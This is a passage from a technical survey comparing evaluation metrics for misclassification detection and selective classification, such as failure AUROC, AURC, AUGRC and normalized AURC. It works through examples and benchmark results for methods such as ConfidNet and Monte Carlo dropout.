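| Predictive uncertainty quantification | no positive case; it compares the class probabilities with the true label | familiar inputs, occasionally corrupted ones | negative log-likelihood, Brier score | scores that are not class probabilities |
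| Out-of-distribution detection | unfamiliar inputs, whatever the classifier predicts | familiar inputs mixed with new classes | AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar inputs | no method, but it gives no credit for catching errors on familiar inputs |

Two of these tests can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The standard network was better at separating its errors from its correct predictions on CIFAR-100, so a researcher in misclassification detection would have chosen it. A researcher in out-of-distribution detection would have chosen the CutMix network, which was better at telling CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits.

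Selective classification comes closest to the actual task because it counts the errors that a system accepts, but its results depend on the chosen coverage, the share of inputs accepted. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* and found pairs whose ranking changes with coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold brought its accuracy on accepted images above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half. The two networks would therefore rank differently in a paper that reports risk at full coverage than in one that reports it at 40%.

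Two papers can report quite different numbers even for the same method, data and metric. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10, its selective risk at 90% coverage was 1.37%, compared with 2.19% in the original publication. They attribute the improvement mainly to a more accurate classifier, trained with a different network architecture, learning schedule and image augmentations. A new method with a selective risk of 1.8% would beat the published result but not the retrained one.

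### More errors, higher failure AUROC

Failure AUROC measures how well a score separates a given classifier's errors from its correct predictions. If a method changes the classifier, it also changes which predictions count as errors, so the methods are tested on different sets of errors.

Suppose classifier A gets 10 of 100 images wrong and has a failure AUROC of 0.80. Classifier B makes the same 10 errors, and they are just as hard to detect. It also gets 10 more images wrong, but gives these the lowest scores. It ranks the other 90 images in the same order as A does.

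| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions | 10 | 20 |
| Pairs of one right and one wrong prediction | 900 | 1,600 |
| Pairs in which the right prediction scores higher | 720 | 1,440 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |

B's error rate is twice as high, yet its failure AUROC is better. Another way of writing the metric makes the reason plain. With $E$ errors, and $s_i$ for the share of right predictions that score higher than error $i$,

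$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} s_i.$$

Failure AUROC is therefore an average over the errors, so it can rise when a classifier makes more errors that are easy to catch. The original 10 errors average 0.80 and the 10 new ones average 1, which gives 0.90 overall. With 30 new errors instead of 10, the failure AUROC would be 0.95, even though the classifier would be wrong on 40 images out of 100.

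This gives B no advantage in use. If the system rejects the 10 images with the lowest scores, it rejects B's 10 new errors and accepts the 10 original ones, which become silent failures. With A, the same rule leaves at most 10 silent failures, and fewer if any of A's errors are among its 10 lowest scores. A never accepts more errors than B at any coverage, because the two differ only in 10 predictions that A gets right and B gets wrong.

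By the same arithmetic, a method that improves the classifier can score worse on failure detection. Going from B to A removes the easy errors, which lowers failure AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80.

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary methods that give identical confidence scores to the same pictures of apes and bears. One makes the classifier less accurate, another changes which pictures it gets wrong but not how many, and the third doesn't change its predictions. The failure AUROCs differ even though the scores are the same, and the method that makes the classifier less accurate gets the highest one.

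Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues had already given this warning in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020). They wrote that every model "induces its own binary classification problem", so AUROCs for detecting errors cannot be compared directly between models. The doctoral thesis of ConfidNet's first author, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), contains the same warning. Ashukha and colleagues point out that many out-of-distribution tests avoid this particular problem, because whether an image is unfamiliar does not depend on the model. The AUROCs from those tests can be compared across classifiers, but they don't measure how well the classifiers' errors are detected.

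Some papers instead use the area under a precision-recall curve, which is even more sensitive to the number of errors. With errors as the target, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong predictions that the system flags. A random score gets an area about equal to the error rate, so the baseline is higher for a worse classifier. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that differences in this area between models were typically about as large as the differences in their classification performance, which made it hard to tell better detection from a higher error rate. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the metric is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many errors.

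None of this matters when the methods share one frozen classifier, because the errors to detect are the same and a higher failure AUROC means a better ranking. So it is fair to compare ConfidNet with the softmax baseline of the same network. Monte Carlo dropout can make different errors, because it takes its label from the average of many runs, and that label can differ from the one a single run gives.

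### ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout

Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat Monte Carlo dropout on failure AUROC (92.12% to 92.08% on CIFAR-10 and 86.28% to 86.09% on CIFAR-100). They said they wanted to detect a given classifier's errors, not improve its accuracy. In the same paper, which method had the larger precision-recall area depended on the target. ConfidNet led on both datasets when the target was errors (49.94% to 46.40% on CIFAR-10), but dropout led narrowly on both when it was correct predictions (99.27% to 99.24% on CIFAR-10). Dropout would produce this pattern if it left the classifier with fewer errors, since higher accuracy tends to lower the area for errors and raise the area for correct predictions.

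Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison and also measured accuracy. They scored dropout by the highest average probability, whereas Corbière and colleagues had used entropy. The last column below gives the AURC, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Each result is the average of five training runs, with testing on familiar images.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy (higher is better) | Failure AUROC (higher is better) | AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) |
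|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |

ConfidNet again has the higher failure AUROC on both datasets, so the original finding holds. But dropout makes the classifier more accurate and, averaged over the thresholds, leaves fewer silent failures. The differences on CIFAR-10 are so small that they may be noise, but on CIFAR-100 they are substantial. Of the 9,000 CIFAR-100 test images, ConfidNet's classifier gets about 2,400 wrong and the dropout classifier about 2,200. ConfidNet ranks its errors better, but not by enough to make up for the additional 200. The average error rate among accepted predictions is 7.3% with ConfidNet and 6.7% with dropout.

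ConfidNet's rank among all 12 scores also depends heavily on the metric. It ranked first by failure AUROC on both familiar and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but by AURC it ranked sixth on the familiar images and eighth on the corrupted ones. The confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor shifted the other way on CIFAR-10, ranking sixth by failure AUROC and first by AURC, with a classifier that was 94.7% accurate.

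### What log-likelihood and the Brier score measure

Researchers in predictive uncertainty quantification avoid the problem of separate error sets by scoring the probabilities directly. For $N$ test inputs, with $p_{i,k}$ for the probability that the model gives to class $k$ on input $i$, and $y_{i,k}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the two standard metrics are

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln p_{i,\text{true}}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_k (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2.$$

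Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. They only partly measure what matters for deciding which predictions to reject, because they depend on calibration as well as ranking.

Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 45 of 50 clear images and 30 of 50 blurred ones, or 75 of 100 overall. If it gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the clear images and 0.6 on the blurred ones, it is perfectly calibrated. Raising 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the predictions and their ranking by probability unchanged, but makes the probabilities too high. The last column shows the results when every prediction has a probability of 0.75.

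| | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.99 and 0.9 | Always 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.375 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 10% | 10% | 25% on average |

The rescaling makes both proper scores worse, although the system would accept the same images. Moving from the constant 0.75 to the inflated probabilities also makes both scores worse, even though it improves the ranking and leaves accuracy unchanged. Both scores therefore fail the requirement of Traub and colleagues that a metric for selective classification improve whenever the ranking improves and accuracy stays the same.

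The same thing happens with real networks. Ashukha and colleagues compared two ensembles on ImageNet, one of which also averaged its predictions over altered copies of each image. The plain ensemble had the better log-likelihood before temperature scaling, but the other did afterward. They recommend comparing models only at each model's best temperature, which removes the part of the miscalibration that one constant can correct. However, log-likelihood measured this way had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy in their experiments, so it probably provides little information about how well a model ranks its errors once accuracy is accounted for.

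Changing the method itself can also improve ranking while worsening calibration. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small networks to label cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then averaged their probabilities. The average did not differ significantly in accuracy from the better single network. Its AURC was about half as large (0.0022 against 0.0045), but its calibration error rose from 0.0247 to 0.0339. They suggest that averaging pulls the probabilities towards the middle, which may hurt calibration, but also dampens confident errors that only one network makes. The dataset has only 917 images, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, though the AURC was lower in all five parts of the data.

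A second limitation of proper scores is that they need a probability for every class. A Mahalanobis distance doesn't provide these probabilities, and neither does ConfidNet, which outputs a single estimate for the predicted label. One could compute the log-likelihood of the classifier ConfidNet is attached to, but that classifier is frozen, so ConfidNet's output would not affect the result.

Platt scaling partly solves this problem. It fits an S-shaped curve that turns any score into an estimated probability that the classifier is right, and Jaeger and colleagues used it to measure the calibration of scores such as distances and logits. One can then compute a Brier score for the two outcomes "right" and "wrong", as Gogulapati does for scores that are error probabilities. One can test more methods this way, but the Brier score still combines calibration with ranking, so Gogulapati reports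 it and the calibration error separately from the failure AUROC and AURC.

### Reporting accuracy as well

One response to the problem with failure AUROC is to report accuracy next to it, as many papers do. Readers would then see that classifier B makes twice as many errors as A. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which covers networks that combine several kinds of input, reports accuracy alongside failure AUROC, AURC and the share of errors accepted when the system accepts 95% of correct predictions. It tests only on known classes.

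Jaeger and colleagues agree that reporting accuracy alongside failure AUROC makes the effect visible. If one method wins on both, the comparison is settled. If each wins on one, somebody has to decide how much accuracy a point of failure AUROC is worth, which the two numbers don't determine. On CIFAR-100, dropout wins if accuracy and failure AUROC are added (163.0 to ConfidNet's 162.2), but ConfidNet wins if failure AUROC is counted twice (251.1 to 250.5). The invented classifiers A and B tie with a plain sum of 1.70, although A is at least as good as B at every coverage.

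Galil and colleagues see the separation as an advantage. They argue that if a metric includes accuracy, a researcher cannot tell whether an improvement came from better ranking or from a better classifier, which makes it harder to develop scores. They give the example of two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but always states 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acts only on the predictions B makes with 0.6 confidence is therefore never wrong. Failure AUROC reflects this, with 1 for B and 0.5 for A, but log-likelihood, the Brier score, calibration error and AURC do not.

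This is a good argument for failure AUROC as a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't settle which model to use. Suppose, as in Chow's rule, that an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$. Accepting all of A's predictions costs 0.05 per share on average. B has to reject 60% of the shares, which costs $0.6d$. B is therefore cheaper only if

$$0.6\,d < 0.05, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad d < \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

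An investor who loses little by passing up a share should use B, and one who needs a prediction for nearly every share should use A. Galil and colleagues say that the right metric depends on the task. They recommend that a user who knows the required accuracy measure how much coverage each system offers at that accuracy, which lets the user compare systems without having to weight two numbers. People who publish general-purpose methods usually have no such accuracy requirement.

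## Which single metric can rank every method?

To compare methods without knowing which threshold users will choose, researchers need a metric that averages over all thresholds, works for any kind of score, and credits a method for preventing errors as well as catching them. Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Two years later Traub and colleagues, who included three of the four researchers who had recommended AURC, argued that it was flawed and proposed AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve.

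### How AURC works

Jaeger and colleagues started from failure AUROC because a useful score has to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. They then looked for a way to include the classifier's accuracy. AURC penalizes every error, whereas most ranking metrics do not penalize an error that the score ranks below every correct prediction, even if the method itself caused the error.

To compute it, sort the $n$ test predictions from most to least confident, and let $e_j$ be 1 if the prediction at rank $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accept the first prediction, then the first two, and so on. The selective risk after $k$ acceptances, and its average, are

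$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j, \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

A perfect classifier gets an AURC of 0. A confidence score that ranks predictions at random gets an AURC equal, on average, to the classifier's error rate. Researchers in selective classification had already defined AURC, but mostly as a step in deriving another metric. Jaeger and colleagues reported it as their main result because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number without anyone having to choose how to weight the two.

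Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and gets one wrong. If the wrong prediction is the most confident, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and their average, the AURC, is 0.457. The AURC is 0.157 if the wrong prediction ranks third in confidence and 0.040 if it ranks last. Moving the error up past two correct predictions therefore raises the AURC by 0.117 when it starts in last place, but by 0.300 when it starts in third.

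### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues trace this imbalance to the selective risk, the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it. A patient whose result has been accepted may well want that number, but Traub and colleagues argue that it should not be averaged over thresholds, because a general assessment should cover every input, including those the system might reject. They therefore use the generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. If a system accepts 80 of 100 images and gets 4 of those wrong, its selective risk is 5% and its generalized risk is 4%.

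$$G_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j = \frac{k}{n}\,R_k, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_k$$

Here are both metrics for the five predictions:

| Rank of the error | Selective risk after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 acceptances | AURC | Generalized risk after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 acceptances | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.457 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 |
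| 3 | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.157 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20 | 0.040 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.04 |

Each place the error climbs adds 0.04 to AUGRC. For AURC, climbing from fifth to fourth adds 0.05 and climbing from second to first adds 0.20. In general, moving an error up from rank $j+1$ to rank $j$ adds $1/n^2$ to AUGRC and $1/(nj)$ to AURC, so the effect on AURC is largest at the top of the ranking.

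On a large test set the difference becomes extreme. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is an average over all predictions in which each error has a weight of $-\ln c$, where $c$ is the coverage at which the system first accepts it. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is $1-c$. Dividing each by its average (1 for AURC and 1/2 for AUGRC) makes them comparable:

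| Where the error ranks | Relative weight in AURC | Relative weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| at the top 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| at the top 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| at the top 10% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| in the middle | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| at the top 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

AURC and AUGRC give an error equal weight at a coverage of about 20%. AURC therefore puts more weight than AUGRC on errors among the most confident fifth of predictions and less on all other errors.

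### Five requirements for a metric

Traub and colleagues list five properties that a metric for general comparisons should have. For each property, the last column shows which of AURC, failure AUROC, log-likelihood and the Brier score they judge to clearly lack it.

| Requirement | What it means | Which metrics lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The metric responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the score's ranking | failure AUROC |
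| Monotonicity | If accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed, the metric improves | AURC, failure AUROC, log-likelihood, Brier score |
| Ranking interpretability | The ranking part measures how many places separate the order from a perfect one | AURC |
| Score flexibility | The metric accepts any confidence score | log-likelihood, Brier score |
| Error flexibility | The metric can use other measures of error than right or wrong | failure AUROC, log-likelihood, Brier score |

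Error flexibility matters when a prediction can be partly wrong. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), which includes networks that outline brain tumours, computes AURC using one minus the Dice score as the error. The Dice score measures how much the predicted and true outlines overlap, so a slightly misplaced outline counts as a small error. AUGRC also accepts graded errors, and Traub and colleagues suspect that such errors worsen AURC's heavy weighting of confident mistakes.

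Some metrics violate monotonicity badly. Traub and colleagues show that with F1-AUC, an earlier metric for which higher is better, a perfect classifier scores 0.61, while one that is right only 56% of the time scores 0.71 if all its errors rank last.

They show that AURC fails as well, using three scores that each rank 20 predictions. The first two have equal accuracy and equal failure AUROC, but the second has the better AURC. The third has lower accuracy and lower failure AUROC than the first, yet it too has the better AURC. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern:

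| | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
| Score Y | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
| Score Z | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.088 |

Score X ranks three of its four errors last. The fourth ranks first and accounts for 0.180 of X's AURC of 0.195. Score Z therefore has a better AURC than X, although its classifier is less accurate and its failure AUROC is lower.

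The same reversal occurred with real networks. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the reserve from Deep Gamblers with the predictive entropy of Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had the more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better, but a few of its most confident errors, out of 446 in total, gave it a worse AURC than dropout. The researchers found that the images behind both methods' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore exaggerate the effect of mistakes in the test labels.

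On the 9,000-image CIFAR-10 test set used in these experiments, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 0.00108 to AURC. One mislabelled photograph could therefore change AURC by twelve times the difference between ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. The same photograph could add at most 0.00011 to AUGRC, about a third of the difference between Deep Gamblers (0.00440) and dropout entropy (0.00473) on that dataset.

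### What determines AUGRC

AUGRC is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong and the system accepts it when the threshold is set at the score of another randomly chosen prediction. It therefore depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC.

1. The second prediction is wrong with probability $1-\text{acc}$, where acc is the accuracy.
2. The first prediction is right with probability acc. In that case the wrong prediction outranks it with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$, by the definition of failure AUROC.
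3. The first prediction is wrong with probability $1-\text{acc}$. In that case either of the two wrong predictions is equally likely to rank higher, so the probability is $1/2$.

Putting these together gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{acc})\left[\text{acc}\,(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{1-\text{acc}}{2}\right].$$

Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score, but by their formula that probability is twice the AUGRC.

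The formula correctly gives classifier A a lower (better) AUGRC than classifier B, even though B has the higher failure AUROC. A has an accuracy of 0.9 and a failure AUROC of 0.80, so its AUGRC is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05), or 0.023. B has an accuracy of 0.8 and a failure AUROC of 0.90, so its AUGRC is 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.10), or 0.036.

If the score ranks perfectly, only $(1-\text{acc})^2/2$ remains, and only a better classifier can reduce it. The rest depends on how well the score ranks. With the accuracies and failure AUROCs that Jaeger and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100, the two parts are 0.0356 and 0.0217 for ConfidNet, and 0.0300 and 0.0231 for Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet's better ranking lowers its total by 0.0014, but its less accurate classifier raises it by 0.0056. The totals, 0.0574 and 0.0531, almost exactly match the 0.0575 and 0.0531 that Traub and colleagues measured.

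The formula also sets the relative weight of accuracy and failure AUROC, which reporting the two separately does not. Near the CIFAR-100 results, a percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC about 1.7 times as much as a percentage point of failure AUROC. At an accuracy of 95% and a failure AUROC of 93%, the ratio is about 2.4. These ratios follow from weighting every level of coverage equally in the average, so a user who cares about only some levels might prefer different ratios.

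When several scores use the same frozen classifier, accuracy is the same for all of them, so AUGRC and failure AUROC rank them identically. Reporting both metrics then adds no independent evidence.

For the five predictions, the formula gives 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02, while the sum gave 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, explains that they differ because the formula corresponds to drawing straight lines between the points of the curve, while the sum uses the value at the end of each step. The sum is always larger by the error rate divided by $2n$, which Kuboyama notes can change a comparison between classifiers with different error rates. With 9,000 images and an error rate of 25%, the gap is only about 0.00001.

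### How much the ranking of methods changes

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice by ranking 13 scores by AURC and AUGRC on six datasets: iWildCam (wildlife photographs), CAMELYON-17 (cancer slides), BREEDS, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). Using the experimental setup of Jaeger and colleagues, they drew 500 random resamples of each test set, ranked the scores in each one and averaged the ranks. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. All these rankings used familiar test images.

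They also published ranks from the original test sets, without resampling, which show how far individual scores moved:

| Dataset | Score | Rank by AURC | Rank by AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep Gamblers, reserve | 8 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 9 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout, predictive entropy | 5 | 7 |
| BREEDS | Deep Gamblers, predictive entropy | 7 | 2 |
| BREEDS | Softmax baseline | 6 | 4 |
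| BREEDS | Monte Carlo dropout, highest average probability | 3 | 7 |
| BREEDS | Monte Carlo dropout, predictive entropy | 4 | 9 |
| SVHN | Monte Carlo dropout, highest average probability | 4 | 2 |
| SVHN | Monte Carlo dropout, predictive entropy | 6 | 9 |

Some of these changes come mostly from differences in training settings, because the researchers used each metric to choose the settings as well as to rank the results. When they used the same settings for both metrics, the entropy score from Deep Gamblers ranked first on BREEDS by AURC and second by AUGRC, so most of its rise from seventh place came from the settings rather than from how the metrics score a given network.

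The gaps between scores can also be tiny. On BREEDS, the scores in fourth to seventh place have AUGRCs between 0.00686 and 0.00689.

On the original test sets, the top three differed between the two metrics on only three of the six datasets (BREEDS, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), and on only CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the settings were the same. Both metrics put the same score, or group of tied scores, first on all six. The choice of metric can clearly change how a particular method looks, as it did for Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10, but "5 of 6" overstates the disagreement.

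### Excess and normalized AURC

A value of AURC is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the task is. An AURC of 0.05 is poor for a classifier that is right 95% of the time, since a random score would do as well, but good for one that is right 70% of the time. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts the best AURC that the classifier could have achieved. If the classifier has error rate $r$, a perfect score makes no errors up to a coverage of $1-r$. At any higher coverage $c$, the selective risk is $1-(1-r)/c$. The area under this curve is

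$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

and the excess AURC is $\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*$. A perfect score gets 0 whatever the accuracy of the classifier.

Jaeger and colleagues object that subtracting $\text{AURC}^*$ removes the reason for using AURC. A method that makes the classifier worse also raises $\text{AURC}^*$, so the subtraction cancels part of the method's penalty. In their view, excess AURC is in effect another pure ranking metric, with the same weakness as failure AUROC.

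Galil and colleagues, who want a pure ranking metric, object that excess AURC isn't one. In their example, two models should be rated equally for ranking but have AURCs of 0.8 and 0.2. These AURCs match what random scores would get on classifiers with error rates of 80% and 20%. Subtracting the best possible values, 0.482 and 0.022, leaves excesses of 0.318 and 0.178, so the more accurate model still looks better.

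*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) corrects this by dividing the excess by the excess of a random score, whose AURC equals the error rate:

$$\text{normalized AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{r-\text{AURC}^*}.$$

A perfect confidence score now gets 0 and a random one gets 1 for any classifier, so Galil and colleagues' two models tie. The paper recommends normalized AURC over failure AUROC for scores with adjustable settings because, for a given classifier, the settings that minimize normalized AURC also minimize AURC, while those that maximize failure AUROC may not. Traub and colleagues reply that normalized AURC is only a rescaled AURC and still gives too much weight to confident errors.

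Applying all these metrics to ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of metric. Jaeger and colleagues reported the accuracies, failure AUROCs and AURCs, and the other values follow from the formulas.

| Metric | ConfidNet | Monte Carlo dropout | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% | dropout |
| Failure AUROC | 88.9% | 87.5% | ConfidNet |
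| AURC × 1,000 | 72.7 | 67.0 | dropout |
| Excess AURC × 1,000 | 33.4 | 34.2 | ConfidNet |
| Normalized AURC | 0.147 | 0.161 | ConfidNet |
| AUGRC × 1,000 | 57.4 | 53.1 | dropout |

ConfidNet ranks higher on the metrics that remove most of the effect of accuracy, while dropout ranks higher on those that include it in full. AURC and AUGRC rank this pair in the same order. Excess and normalized AURC rank the pair in the wrong order for someone choosing a whole system. This problem doesn't arise when every score uses the same frozen classifier, because subtracting or dividing by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

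### The case for keeping AURC

The claim that AURC violates monotonicity depends on using failure AUROC to measure ranking quality. AURC always improves when a correct prediction swaps places with an incorrect one ranked just above it. The two metrics can disagree only when one confidence score ranks predictions better than another in one part of the list and worse in a different part, because they weight those parts differently.

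Scores X and Y are such a case. If the system accepts 60% of the predictions, none of the accepted ones are wrong with Y, but one in twelve is wrong with X. If it accepts 80%, a quarter of the accepted predictions are wrong with Y, but only one in sixteen with X. The two scores are equal by AUGRC, and Y is better by AURC. Someone who plans to accept only the most confident predictions should prefer Y, and might reasonably want a metric that puts extra weight on confident errors.

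Some researchers use this weighting in training. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares it to the inverse focal loss, which emphasizes examples on which the network is already confident. Zhou and colleagues continued training existing networks with an estimate of AURC as the loss function, replacing the right-or-wrong error in the formula with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the AURC on test images was 0.0447, compared with 0.0497 after training with ordinary cross-entropy. Researchers can therefore optimize AURC directly, though this result doesn't show whether users should want them to.

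In a deployed system the disagreement largely disappears, because the system runs at one threshold. Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so at equal coverage both rank methods in the same order. AURC and AUGRC differ only in how they average over coverages, most of which the system will never use. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for judging a system at a fixed threshold, and suggest computing AUGRC over part of the curve when a user can rule out some levels of coverage.

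A metric averaged over many thresholds can mislead about a particular one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a system can have a good area under its risk curve because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet be the worse choice at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments with Monte Carlo dropout. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) compared three uncertainty scores for choosing which scans a radiologist should review. Two of them beat mutual information on both AURC and AUGRC, but none was consistently best on practical outcomes, such as how many scans needed review.

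A user with a fixed requirement can test for it directly. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, reports AURC and each score's coverage at a chosen maximum risk. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, first check whether the requirement can be met. They tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and the best put the right disease first in 4.6% of cases. Even if a perfect score accepted only 10% of cases, at most 46% of the accepted diagnoses would be correct. A target of 50% is therefore impossible at that coverage, which an average over all coverages would not reveal.

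Neither metric, in its usual form, distinguishes a serious error from a minor one. Suppose two systems make errors at the same confidence ranks, but one is most confident about a missed tumour and the other about a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models whose errors differ in severity, proves that such systems have the same AURC and excess AURC. The same holds for any metric that depends only on which ranks contain errors, including AUGRC when it counts predictions as simply right or wrong. AURC can even give a better score to the system that is worse once severity is counted. Using the severity of each mistake as its error value would solve the problem for either metric, but somebody has to assign the severities.

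### Estimating the areas from small samples

Selective risk is hardest to estimate at low coverage, where it depends on only a few predictions. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) favours AURC as a performance measure but warns that its estimate may not converge as coverage approaches zero.

Zhou and colleagues studied how much this matters by treating a full test set as the population, splitting it into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and comparing each batch's AURC with the full value. The usual formula is biased on small samples, but they prove that its error shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ as the sample grows. (The abstract gives a faster rate, but the proof supports this one.) Going from 100 examples to 10,000 therefore reduces the bound on the error about sevenfold. SELE, a simpler approximation that other researchers had proposed for training, was usually far too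 low, and doubling it tended to overshoot.

The uncertainty is concentrated at the top of the ranking. By Zhou and colleagues' approximation, the typical error in a prediction's weight with 1,000 examples is about 0.03 in the middle of the ranking and 0.7 at the top 0.1%. AUGRC is less sensitive to this uncertainty because no single misclassification can contribute more than $1/n$.

Even so, comparing systems by AUGRC takes many labels. Finding the more accurate of two classifiers only requires labeling the examples on which they disagree. Kuboyama shows that those labels aren't enough for AUGRC, because two systems can make identical predictions but rank them differently by confidence. Suppose both classify two scans as healthy, but system A is more confident about the first scan and system B about the second. B is better if only the first scan is unhealthy, and A is better if only the second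 is. Choosing between them therefore requires the true label of at least one scan.

Kuboyama ran 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling the examples on which the systems disagreed was always enough to identify the most accurate system, but never enough to identify the one with the lowest AUGRC. Proving which system had the lowest AUGRC required labels for 56% to 57% of the examples on average, even when the labels were chosen with hindsight. In another test, on pretrained image classifiers, finding the exact best score required between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

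### What researchers reported in 2026

Researchers still haven't settled on one metric. Gogulapati reports AURC and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports AURC and failure AUROC, and Li and colleagues extend AURC to systems that use two scores. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) uses AUGRC as its main measure of uncertainty for classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. Sadib and colleagues report both AURC and AUGRC.

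Shin and Kim use excess AURC as their main metric and AUGRC as additional evidence. They say they follow the protocol of Jaeger and colleagues, who actually recommended plain AURC and argued against the excess version. Shin and Kim's method adds a score to an existing classifier without retraining it, so subtracting the optimal AURC does not affect how the method compares with the softmax baseline on the same network. The subtraction does affect their comparisons across networks of different accuracy, where Galil and colleagues' objection applies.

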